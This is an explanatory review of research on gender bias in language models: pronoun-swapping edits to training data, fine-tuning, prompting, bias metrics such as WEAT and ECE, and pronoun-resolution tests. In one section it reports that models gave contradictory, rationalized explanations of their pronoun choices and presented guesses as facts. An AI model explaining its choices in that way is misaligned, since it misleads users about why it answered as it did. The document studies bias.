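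This version of WinoBias is a weak test of the edit. About half of its occupations are mostly female, so a model that always answered "her" would score about 0.5 and appear unbiased. Training on a surplus of feminine pronouns could make a model do this. But that wouldn't fully explain why the largest model scored below 0.5, which requires choosing "him" more often for mostly female occupations than for mostly male ones. One possible reason for the low score is that the edit changed many more pronouns in text about mechanics than in text about nurses. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns.

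Biderman and colleagues also used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The score is the share of pairs for which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence. The edit lowered this score as well, most clearly for the larger models, which had started out more biased. But the scores were noisy during training, and they leave open whether the models' bias fluctuated or the test is unreliable. The edit did little harm to the models' general ability to predict words.

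The tests have problems, but each pair of models started from the same saved copy and trained on the same text apart from the pronouns, so the pronouns most likely caused the consistent differences. The results also show that a model's gender associations can still change after 93% of its training.

### Editing only documents that mention a profession

Nadkarni and colleagues made a more targeted edit in the training of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They worked in four steps:

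1. They took a saved copy of the model and asked it whom the pronoun refers to in 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences. They kept the pairs in which the model was right about the pro-stereotypical sentence and wrong about the anti-stereotypical one.
2. In the text the model had trained on just before that point, they searched for documents that mention the professions in those pairs.
3. In these documents, they changed all the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. If the profession was mostly male, "he" became "she". If it was mostly female, "she" became "he".
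4. They returned to an earlier copy of the model and repeated that stretch of training with the edited documents.

The researchers used a program that analyses grammar to help swap possessives, since "his" becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his". They ran separate experiments for mostly male and mostly female professions. The percentages in the table refer to the repeated stretch of text.

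| Model | Professions | Sentence pairs | Documents edited | Tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Mostly male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | Mostly female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | Mostly male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | Mostly female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The stereotype gap shrank in all four cases. The smaller model had both the larger gap and the larger reduction. In this test the model answers with a profession, so a general preference for one pronoun can't produce the improvement as easily as in the Pythia experiment.

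These gaps aren't comparable in size with those in other WinoBias studies, because the researchers kept only pairs that the model had answered in a stereotyped way. The gap in the saved copy was therefore 100 points by definition. Some of those answers will have been close calls that could change in a new training run, so the gap could shrink even if the training text were not edited.

The appropriate comparison is therefore with a model retrained on the unedited text, and Nadkarni and colleagues make it. They also ran each version three times, because runs with the same starting point and the same text in the same order had still given different results, which they attribute to splitting the work among many processors. Repetition is especially important for the larger model, because one changed answer among 18 pairs moves the gap by almost 6 points.

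The search for documents was deliberately simple and required only that a profession and a pronoun occur in the same document, even if the pronoun referred to someone else. If an article about a carpenter also mentions his brother and a male customer, the edit changes the pronouns for all three. The model may have learned from sentences in which a carpenter is "she", or from the mix of pronouns in the rest of the document. To separate these two effects, researchers would have to know whom each pronoun refers to. For so many documents, that would take an automatic coreference system, which could have its own gender biases.

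Some bias remained, and Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that the edited pronouns were not its only cause. Earlier training on unedited text may also have contributed, since the edit covered only the last 500 of 6,000 training steps for the smaller model and the last 150 of 2,150 for the larger one. Names and words like "father", which the edit left unchanged, may have contributed too. Both models were at an early stage of pretraining, so the effect on a finished model could be different.

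### Fine-tuning on anti-stereotypical sentences

Developers who can't repeat any pretraining can still train a finished system on additional text. Levy and colleagues fine-tuned SpanBERT on the anti-stereotypical sentences in BUG, their collection of natural sentences about people with professions. They tested it on Gold BUG, the human-checked part of the collection.

| SpanBERT | Accuracy | Masculine − feminine | Stereotype gap |
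|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 65.1 | 10.2 | 6.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 64.1 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

The stereotype gap halved, but the share of wrong answers rose slightly, from 34.9% to 35.9%. The paper describes the smaller gap as an error reduction of about 50%.

It is also unclear whether the test sentences were excluded from training. Levy and colleagues call them held out, but they report fine-tuning on 29,900 sentences, and BUG has only 29,877 anti-stereotypical sentences in total. That total appears to include the 420 in Gold BUG. If the system trained on those 420, that could explain part of its improvement.

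Even with a clean test, this experiment would provide weaker evidence about causes than editing the original text. Fine-tuning on examples that contradict a stereotype could reduce a bias wherever it came from, including the pretraining corpus, the noun patterns in OntoNotes or both. The result shows that new data can weaken the bias, which is useful to a developer, but it doesn't identify the text that produced the bias. One-sided training could also create the opposite bias, as it apparently did in the largest Pythia model.

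*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) continues the pretraining of BERT and similar models on news sentences, each paired with a gender-swapped copy. For example, "The guy programmed at his computer" is paired with a version about a woman. The paper selects sentences that mention one of the 60 occupations in its own experiments, so an improvement on those occupations would not show that the models had changed their associations with other occupations.

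### Retraining small models from the start

Researchers have to train a model from scratch to learn how edited text affects it from the beginning of training. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) made this practical by using a small model similar to BERT. Its training text contains about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old may have encountered, and includes children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. One training run takes just over 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

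They first checked whether the small model is a good stand-in for BERT by applying existing methods for reducing bias to both. The resulting changes in bias and performance were very similar, with a correlation of 0.98. This figure probably overstates the similarity because it comes from a handful of methods and uses the weighting of bias and performance that maximizes the correlation.

For their main experiment, the researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59% larger. Because repeating so much text could itself affect the model, they trained a control model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. Both models learned more slowly at first, but only the one with swapped sentences showed a clear reduction in bias. Four runs with different random starting points gave consistent results. Zhao and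 colleagues had no such control, although their swapped copy doubled the training text.

Trhlik and colleagues used the same approach for toxic and hateful sentences, which made up 3.39% of the corpus. Removing them reduced bias significantly, and more than removing the same number of harmless sentences did. Performance suffered equally in both cases, so the effect on bias came from removing the toxic content, not from shrinking the corpus. When a large language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely instead, bias fell surprisingly little. The researchers suspect that the rewriting introduced that model's own biases.

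The most effective edit used a language model to change references to gender or race at random throughout the corpus. It altered 85% of the passages, mostly by changing gender, and reduced bias more than simple swapping while slightly improving performance. The researchers think the greater variety of wording helped, but the edit also covered race, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

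The bias score in this study is an average of CrowS-Pairs and a similar test, StereoSet. It doesn't include a coreference test because the small models don't understand language well enough for such tasks. The experiments are good evidence that training on edited text changes a model's stereotyped associations, but they don't show whether the model would resolve pronouns differently. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using small models to find promising methods and then confirming the results on larger ones.

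### Early and late edits

Training an existing model further on edited text takes much less compute than training a new model on edited text from the start, so developers need to know whether it works as well. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained 25 BERT models on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They then trained each model for another 50,000 steps on text with swapped pronouns, and trained 25 new models on swapped text from the start.

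For each model, they trained simple coreference systems on OntoNotes and tested them on Winogender. They measured bias as Rudinger and colleagues had, by correlating the systems' preferences with US employment figures.

| Pretraining text | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.6% | 0.42 |
| Original, then 50,000 steps of swapped text | 62.3% | 0.26 |
| Swapped text throughout | 62.2% | 0.19 |

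The late edit added only 2.5% to the 2 million steps of the original training, but it achieved about 70% of the reduction that came from swapping throughout. The difference between the late and full edits was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the full edit is significantly better if the 60 occupations in Winogender are treated as the only ones of interest (p = 0.005). The uncertainty is therefore mainly about whether the full edit's advantage extends to other occupations.

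The 25 models also show that a single run can be misleading. With the original text, the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending only on the random starting values and the order of the examples. A researcher with one model of each kind could easily have found the full edit worse than the late one. The fall from 26.6 to 1.1 in the WinoBias study is probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences between its versions are less certain because the paper reports no repeated training runs.

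The correlation didn't reach zero even with swapped text throughout pretraining. One likely reason is that Sellam and colleagues trained the coreference systems on the original OntoNotes, which mentions more men than women. In the WinoBias study, the gap almost disappeared only when the researchers changed both OntoNotes and the word vectors.

Changing the training method can also reduce gendered correlations, without any change to the data. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared swapped text with dropout, the standard practice of randomly disabling parts of a network during training. In a larger BERT model, swapped text reduced the Winogender correlation from 0.37 to 0.25, while extra dropout reduced it to 0.10. But dropout also lowered the model's coreference score on OntoNotes from 0.93 to 0.88, compared with 0.92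 for swapped text, so weaker performance may account for some of dropout's effect.

The benefit of swapped text also depended on the task. One test measured whether a sentence about a nurse is more similar to the same sentence about a woman than to one about a man. In that test, the correlation with the workforce fell from 0.56 to 0.06. But when the model had to identify people's professions from their biographies, the measured bias did not fall.

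Later training can also shift a model's gender associations. Gadhia and colleagues found a shift towards female workers in OLMo 3 that grew with each stage after pretraining. A developer who balanced only the pretraining corpus would therefore still need to test the model again after every later stage.

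## Whether bias carries over between training stages and tasks

In 2017, Rudinger and colleagues found stereotypes in the sentences that crowdworkers wrote for SNLI, but they didn't test whether inference models learn them. Later researchers tested models trained on SNLI. Others measured bias at one stage of a system's development and again at a later stage to find out how much carries over.

### Inference models trained on SNLI and MNLI

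In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021) tested three pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa and BART. They fine-tuned one copy of each on SNLI and another on MNLI, which gave them six inference models.

The premises are short sentences about workers of unstated gender, such as "A nurse is sitting on a bench in the park." The researchers took these from existing NLI datasets, dropped any with names or gendered words, and swapped in other job titles until each of 38 occupations had the same number of premises. They paired every premise with two hypotheses, one stating that the text talks about a female occupation and the other that it talks about a male occupation. A model that ignores gender should give both hypotheses the same label.

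Neither hypothesis follows from the sentence about the bench, so the natural label for both is "neutral". But the researchers removed that option and counted only entailment and contradiction, so a model that would have answered "neutral" both times can still count as biased. The wording is also ambiguous, because "a female occupation" can mean one in which most workers are women. A model that accepts this description of nursing may be right about the workforce without assuming that the nurse on the bench is a woman.

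The next table gives the results for premises from the dataset each model was trained on. The probability difference is the average gap, in percentage points, between the entailment probabilities of the two hypotheses. In the last column, 50% means that the model does not lean towards the stereotype.

| Trained on | Model | Pairs with different labels | Probability difference | Pairs favouring the stereotype |
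|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 49.0% | 43.0 | 70.1% |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 27.9% | 27.2 | 77.8% |
| SNLI | BART | 38.8% | 34.9 | 74.0% |
| MNLI | BERT | 28.1% | 24.1 | 69.8% |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 35.7% | 21.9 | 65.1% |
| MNLI | BART | 14.4% | 16.3 | 66.8% |

Swapping the word "male" for "female", or the reverse, changed the label in 14% to 49% of pairs. The last column combines two tendencies. The models associate gender with particular jobs, but they also tend to prefer "male" whatever the job. BERT trained on SNLI favoured the stereotyped hypothesis for 98% of the premises about mostly male jobs, but for only 37% of those about mostly female jobs, such as nurse and receptionist, where it usually preferred "male". All three models trained on MNLI also preferred "male" for 60% to 70% of the premises about mostly female jobs, though the models preferred it far more often for mostly male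 jobs.

The direction of the bias also depends on the wording. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues tried hypotheses that repeat part of the premise, such as "A male profession, accountant, is spoken of". The share of pairs favouring the stereotype fell to between 48% and 54% on premises from the models' own training datasets, which is almost no lean, and was between 56% and 71% on premises from other datasets. With the new wordings, the models still gave different labels to the two hypotheses in many pairs. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the models react to gender than that they react in a stereotyped way.

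### The dataset or the model beneath it

Sharma and colleagues also added gender-swapped copies of the training sentences that mention occupations, much as Zhao and colleagues did with OntoNotes. The table shows the probability difference before and after they added these copies.

| Model | SNLI, before | SNLI, after | MNLI, before | MNLI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.0 | 35.0 | 24.1 | 14.6 |
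| RoBERTa | 27.2 | 34.0 | 21.9 | 21.0 |
| BART | 34.9 | 31.7 | 16.3 | 21.3 |

Accuracy on the ordinary inference task changed by less than a point. The swapped copies clearly helped BERT, but RoBERTa became more biased on SNLI and BART on MNLI. The paper describes a slight improvement for these two models, but its figures don't support this. With only one model of each kind, some of the changes in either direction could be due to chance.

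The researchers attribute the bias that remained in RoBERTa and BART to pretraining. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The swapping covered only sentences with occupations, so it left most of SNLI's other stereotypes in place, including those about gossip and husbands. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers acknowledge that after fine-tuning they "can no longer conclusively determine the source of the bias".

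The choice of crowdsourced data for fine-tuning seems to affect bias, at least for BERT and BART. The models trained on SNLI and on MNLI started from the same pretrained models. On premises from two other datasets, BERT's probability difference was 41.6 after training on SNLI and 31.0 after training on MNLI. The figures were 33.9 and 20.9 for BART, and 26.6 and 24.9 for RoBERTa. But SNLI and MNLI differ in subject matter and style as well as in their stereotypes. Researchers could test whether the stereotyped sentences are responsible by removing them from SNLI, retraining the model, and comparing it with one trained on SNLI with equally many harmless sentences removed.

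### Bias in word vectors

Before large pretrained models became standard, many researchers tried to remove gender associations from word vectors, assuming that the systems built on them would then be less biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found no earlier study that had confirmed this. They compared intrinsic bias, measured in the vectors, with extrinsic bias, measured in a finished system's behavior.

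Their intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It first calculates how much closer a word $t$ is to a list of male words $M$ than to a list of female words $F$:

$$a(t)=\operatorname*{mean}_{m\in M}\cos(t,m)-\operatorname*{mean}_{f\in F}\cos(t,f)$$

The cosine is high when two vectors point in similar directions. WEAT then compares two lists of target words, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and divides by the spread of the scores:

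$$\mathrm{WEAT}=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{t\in T_1}a(t)-\operatorname*{mean}_{t\in T_2}a(t)}{\operatorname*{SD}_{t\in T_1\cup T_2}a(t)}$$

Suppose "engineer" has an average cosine of 0.40 with the male words and 0.25 with the female words. Its score is the first average minus the second, or 0.15. If "nurse" averages 0.20 and 0.45, its score is −0.25. The two scores differ by 0.40 before division by the spread.

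The researchers made vectors with many levels of bias to test whether the two kinds of bias rise and fall together. They made some by dropping stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text, and others by moving finished vectors closer together or further apart. They then trained the 2017 neural coreference system on OntoNotes with each version and tested it on WinoBias. They also trained systems to detect hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

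No correlation held across all conditions. Coreference came closest, with a moderate positive correlation for vectors from the program word2vec but none for those from fastText. The researchers suggest that fastText is harder to edit because it builds each word's vector from fragments that many other words share. For hate speech against migrants in Spanish, they compared names associated with migrants and non-migrants. They found a positive correlation in only one narrow condition and think it is probably noise.

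Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that WEAT and WinoBias had been measuring different stereotypes. The standard WEAT lists compare words for careers, math and science with words for family and the arts, whereas WinoBias is about particular jobs. Katô and Miyao built new WEAT lists from WinoBias, with its occupations as the targets and "he", "him", "she" and "her" as the gendered words. Across 45 versions of the vectors, WEAT scores from these lists had correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 with the stereotype gap. With the old lists, the correlations were between −0.22 and 0.11.

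Katô and Miyao used the new lists both to measure bias and to decide which associations to strengthen or weaken. With the old lists, they mainly edited words about subjects such as math and art, so it isn't surprising that the bias about jobs didn't change accordingly. The high correlations show that directly changing the link between "nurse" and "she" affects how a coreference system resolves "she". But WEAT isn't a substitute for testing the system, which still had a stereotype gap of about 10 points when WEAT was 0.

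Katô and Miyao found no clear result for race, even with matched word lists. They compared hate speech detection on tweets that a dialect model classed as white-sounding or African American-sounding. WEAT's correlations with the difference in detection between the two groups ranged from −0.23 to 0.24, and none was significant. They suggest that hate speech depends less directly on single words, since a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful.

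These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because pretrained language models have replaced fixed word vectors in most systems. But choosing a suitable internal measure is still difficult. When Orgad and Belinkov recalculated one such measure for language models on WinoBias instead of the dataset used for the task, its strong correlation with the models' behaviour disappeared ($r^2 = 0.025$).

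### Pretraining against fine-tuning data

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) asked the same question about the pretrained model RoBERTa in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, using two tasks other than coreference.

One task was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured bias by how much more probability the model assigned to "she" than to "he" in sentences like "She is a surgeon", adjusted for how common each pronoun is. After fine-tuning, they measured it for each of 28 occupations by dividing the share of women whose occupation the model identified correctly by the same share for men.

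The other task was to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. The researchers looked at 50 terms for people, including terms for races, religions and sexual orientations. Before fine-tuning, they had the model complete sentences about people described by each term and measured how negative the completions were. After fine-tuning, they measured how often the model flagged harmless comments containing the term.

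In the unmodified model, bias before fine-tuning had a correlation with bias afterwards of 0.43 for biographies and 0.59 for toxic comments. The 0.59 covers all 50 terms, so it gives no separate result for race or religion. These correlations are moderate, but they could arise because the pretraining and fine-tuning data contain the same stereotypes, without bias in one stage causing bias in the other. When Steed and colleagues controlled for the fine-tuning data in a regression, that data explained most of the relation. A 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that use "she" went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women to men recognised. The pretrained model's bias made almost no difference.

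Experiments on the model supported the same conclusion. An algorithm that removes gender associations from the pretrained model reduced its bias before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, male surgeons were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons to be recognised. A model with no pretraining learned nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations as the usual model (correlation 0.93).

It would be natural to conclude that only the fine-tuning data matter, but balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation barely changed the pretrained model's bias either. The results for toxic comments help explain why. The researchers deleted comments containing the 50 terms and compared each resulting pattern of bias with that of the ordinary model:

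| Pretrained | Comments with the terms | Correlation with the usual pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Toxic ones removed | 0.99 |
| Yes | All removed | 0.93 |
| No | All kept | 0.64 |
| No | All removed | 0.09 |

The pattern disappeared only when the model had neither pretraining nor any fine-tuning comments containing the terms. Either source alone was enough to reproduce much of it. For example, the pretrained model classed the single word "gay" as toxic, an association it could have learned from the web even if the word never occurred in its fine-tuning data. The model without pretraining was much less accurate on toxic comments (67.4%, compared with 94.3%), so some of the change in its pattern could come from poor performance.

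*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) presents more optimistic results. It adds an intermediate stage in which a model learns one or more tasks with training that penalises bias, before learning a new task without those measures. Steed and colleagues report that this can reduce bias in the new task. They see this as consistent with their own results, since both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

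The RoBERTa study is partly out of date. It shows how a fairly small model behaved after developers fine-tuned it for one narrow task. Many users of larger models describe the task in a prompt instead of fine-tuning the model.

### The same model before and after prompting

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work could lead developers to the dangerous conclusion that bias in a pretrained model doesn't matter for its later uses. They tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on WinoBias, using the same measure of bias before and after prompting.

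Before prompting, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave the two occupations as a continuation of the text. After prompting, the model answered a multiple-choice question about whom the pronoun referred to, with no worked examples in the prompt. They scored each occupation much as Rudinger and colleagues had for Winogender, subtracting how often the model chose it with female pronouns from how often it did with male ones. The next table gives the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction, and the correlation across the 40 occupations.

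| Model | Before prompting | After prompting | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 0.97 |

The correlations are close to 1 even though the bias of the largest model fell by more than half, because they measure whether the same occupations remain the most biased, not the size of the bias.

Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. With 100 anti-stereotypical examples, mostly about the occupations on which Llama 3 8B was most biased, the average bias fell from 27.8 to 15.1 points, but the correlation was still 0.91. When the prompt asked the model to reason step by step before answering, the correlation was 0.98 and the bias was 34.4 points, which was higher than with a plain question.

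Some prompts broke the pattern. Sivakumar and colleagues began one prompt with reversed stereotypes, stating that everyone in a typically female job is a man and everyone in a typically male job is a woman. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation became −0.80, but the average bias rose from 9.9 to 29.0 points. The negative correlation means that the model had acquired the opposite stereotypes, which does not make pronoun resolution more accurate.

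The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B on questions about other groups. In these questions, the text identifies the right answer, and the measure is how often the model associates a group with something negative. They report these correlations between bias before and after prompting, again without worked examples:

| Characteristic | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.98 |
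| Physical appearance | 0.81 |
| Religion | 0.69 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 |
| Nationality | 0.42 |

The reported correlations cover only characteristics with conclusive results, which don't include race. The highest correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The one for age compares only two groups, older people and everyone else, over five repetitions. The points therefore form two clusters, and the correlation will be close to 1 whenever the same group comes out worse both times, which would happen half the time by chance. The WinoBias correlations are much more informative because they cover 40 occupations.

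Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about causes. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so they tested the same model on the same sentences in two ways. One would expect a strong correlation unless the prompt adds new information or changes how the model performs the task.

In a more demanding comparison, the same researchers tested models whose weights had changed, comparing the original pretrained versions of Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon, with correlations between versions of 0.99 and 0.98. This general fine-tuning therefore left the pattern of occupational stereotypes almost unchanged.

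### OLMo 3 from stage to stage

Gadhia and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 after pretraining and after each of three later stages: fine-tuning on instructions and responses, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally training on tasks whose results a program can check.

At each stage, the model wrote short life stories about people in 15 occupations. In half of the experiment, the prompt didn't mention the person's gender, leaving the model to fill in such details. This produced 9,600 stories, and another language model identified the main character's gender. When the prompt had stated the gender, this classifier was right 90.5% of the time.

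The researchers report the change as an odds ratio, where the odds of a female character are the number of stories about women divided by the number about men. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after the instruction stage, 2.77 times as high after the stage with paired answers and 3.14 times as high at the end. The uncertainty ranges for the three stages overlap widely, so the evidence is much stronger for the initial rise than for the later increases.

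At every stage, the share of women among OLMo 3's characters was higher than in the same jobs in the US workforce, except in the most heavily male jobs. After pretraining, the model already overestimated the share of women in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the researchers chose their 15. Part of the jump at the instruction stage could also come from the change in prompt, because the pretrained model continued an unfinished text while the later versions received an instruction.

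More female characters didn't mean fewer stereotypes. Over all stages together, the odds of a woman were more than 1,000 times as high for secretaries as for carpenters. An invented example shows how both can be true. Take a model whose odds of writing about a woman rise by a factor of 3.14 in every job:

| Job | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 5% | 14% |
| Engineer | 30% | 57% |
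| Nurse | 90% | 97% |

The model now writes about women more often in all three jobs, and most of its engineers are women. But the jobs are still in the same order, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.97. By this correlation, which Sivakumar and colleagues use to measure carry-over, almost all of the bias has remained, even though the overall share of women has changed a great deal.

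Later training had a different effect when the prompt stated the person's gender. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the content varied among stories from the same prompt, which a count of female characters would not show. After pretraining, stories about women were slightly more varied than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. After each later stage, they were less varied, by 0.44 to 0.50 standard deviations, because variety had increased much more in stories about men.

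### How the results fit together

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they compare different things.

| Model | Bias measured first | Bias measured later | What happened in between | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | Links between gender and school subjects or family | WinoBias gap | Training a coreference system | None to moderate |
| Word vectors | Links between gender and jobs | WinoBias gap | Training a coreference system | 0.83 to 0.91 |
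| RoBERTa | Probability of "she" with each job | Recognition of women's jobs | Fine-tuning on biographies | 0.43 |
| Four large models | Choice of occupation in WinoBias | Choice of occupation in WinoBias | A prompt | 0.94 or more |

The correlation between the two measures is higher when they are more alike. This is partly because measures of different stereotypes can't agree closely, even if the model stays the same. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) similarly notes in its review of the field that internal measures can disagree with one another and can change without any change in behaviour.

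Fine-tuning and prompting also give a model different amounts of new information about gender. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on hundreds of thousands of biographies, which had their own gender imbalance for each of 28 occupations. A question about a WinoBias sentence contains no such information, and even the longest prompts in the 2025 study had only 100 examples. It makes sense that the training data would have more influence in fine-tuning and the pretrained model would have more in prompting. Instruction data probably fall in between. They can be extensive, as they were for OLMo 3, but most of them have nothing to do with gender and occupation.

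The effect of model size is harder to assess. The largest version of RoBERTa has 355 million parameters, and the models in the prompting study have at least 20 times as many. But they also differ in design and training, and the researchers used different tasks and measures, so the stronger correlations may not be due to size. Within the prompting study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had a slightly lower correlation than the 8-billion one, so there is no sign that bias carries over more strongly in larger models. A direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of a large model on a coreference dataset, prompt another copy, and measure both on the same sentences.

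## Pronoun resolution in current language models

Researchers test general-purpose language models on pronouns either by asking them whom a pronoun refers to or by comparing the probabilities they assign to different continuations. Most models in the pronoun studies below are open models with at most 70 billion parameters or commercial models from 2023 to 2025. The newest models, from 2026, appear in a study of a related task, guessing a writer's gender.

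### The doctor, the nurse and who was late

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, wrote new test sentences because they suspected that models had already seen WinoBias in training. Each sentence mentions a typically male and a typically female occupation, and the pronoun could refer to either, as in "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". Each comes in four versions, which help to separate stereotyping from other ways of choosing an answer:

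| Who phones whom | Pronoun | Always the nurse | Always the caller | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor phones nurse | she | nurse | doctor | nurse |
| Nurse phones doctor | she | nurse | nurse | nurse |
| Doctor phones nurse | he | nurse | doctor | doctor |
| Nurse phones doctor | he | nurse | nurse | doctor |

A model might always choose the nurse because nurses have to report to someone when they are late, or always choose the caller because pronouns often refer to the subject. Either way, its answer would be the same for "she" and "he", whereas an answer based on gender stereotypes would change with the pronoun.

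The researchers wrote 15 such sets, 60 sentences in all, and gave each sentence three times to four models released in 2023. On average, the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the typically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the typically male one when it was "he". If these ratios compare the two occupations, the models gave the stereotyped answer about 87% of the time for "she" and 77% for "he", excluding the few answers that mentioned the ambiguity.

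The models could resolve pronouns against the stereotype when the text supported that reading. In a second set of sentences, such as one in which Mary, the doctor, phones John, the nurse, the models matched the pronoun to the name in 97% to 99% of cases.

None of the original 60 sentences has a right answer, so the stereotyped choices aren't mistakes in the way that failures on WinoBias are. A person who had to guess might also consider who usually does each job. The models' clearer fault was presenting guesses as facts, since only 5% of their first answers mentioned the ambiguity.

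### Reasons that contradict each other

After each answer, Kotek and colleagues asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person. Three of the models usually answered yes, but one answered no 72% of the time. Another explained the ambiguity in over 80% of its replies to this question, although its first answers had almost always named one person.

Between 6% and 16% of each model's explanations relied openly on gender. In one, the reason given was that "she" must be the nurse because the nurse was the only female person in the sentence. In a few cases, the explanation was that "he" could be the husband of a woman in the sentence, which avoided linking "he" to her job, but no explanation introduced a wife in this way.

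Many other explanations appealed to grammar and were wrong. In one sentence, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" or "she" can't go home until the grading is done. A model linked "he" to the professor because "professor" was the closest noun. It linked "she" to the teaching assistant, again citing closeness, although "professor" is closer to the pronoun in both versions. The stated rule can't have produced both answers. Kotek and colleagues call such explanations rationalizations. These explanations don't show what produced the answers, but the contradiction is a good reason not to accept a model's explanation of its choice as evidence that it ignored gender.

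### Choices and probabilities

A multiple-choice question can make it easier for a model to leave a pronoun unresolved. *Different Bias Under Different Criteria* (2024) offers "Unknown" as a third option beside the two occupations and uses only WinoBias sentences that it treats as ambiguous. One example is "The laborer eats more than the receptionist as she is on a diet." But people on a diet usually eat less, so "receptionist" is a sensible answer, and a model that gives it isn't necessarily relying on a stereotype.

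BBQ, a widely used question-answering test of social bias, gives each question two contexts. One contains too little information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other adds a fact that settles the question, sometimes against the stereotype. BBQ covers characteristics such as age, race and religion as well as gender. Its questions are about what people did or what they are like, so it doesn't test pronoun resolution.

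Comparing probabilities avoids the problem of how to phrase the options, but the result can differ from what users see. If a model always outputs the more probable word, a slight preference becomes absolute, much as earlier coreference systems never linked "she" to a manager. Such a model would also still choose "he" if the probability of "he" fell from 95% to 60%, even though its preference would be much weaker.

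Measuring bias from a model's probabilities and from its answers can produce very different figures. In Sivakumar and colleagues' study, the bias in Llama 3 70B's answers was less than half the bias in its probabilities. Neither figure is the true one, since probabilities are better for detecting weak preferences, while answers are closer to what a user would encounter.

Even large commercial models have shown a preference for male pronouns when given a choice. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* reports how often several models preferred the male version of a sentence in the two 2018 tests and in its own dataset, GenderLex. The sentences in GenderLex end with the pronoun, as in "the recipe was crafted by him".

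| | WinoBias | Winogender | GenderLex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 49% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75% | 67% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 71% | 72% |

GPT-4o, the newest of these models, was at least as biased towards "he" as GPT-4 on two of the three datasets. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest figure on WinoBias and the lowest on the other two, so the models' ranking depends on the dataset.

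### Confidence in a stereotype

A model can also be more confident about one pronoun than another. Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into bins by confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\left|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

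Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90% and gets 45 of them (75%) right. It gives another 40 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 24 (60%) right. The first bin is off by 15 points and the second by none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

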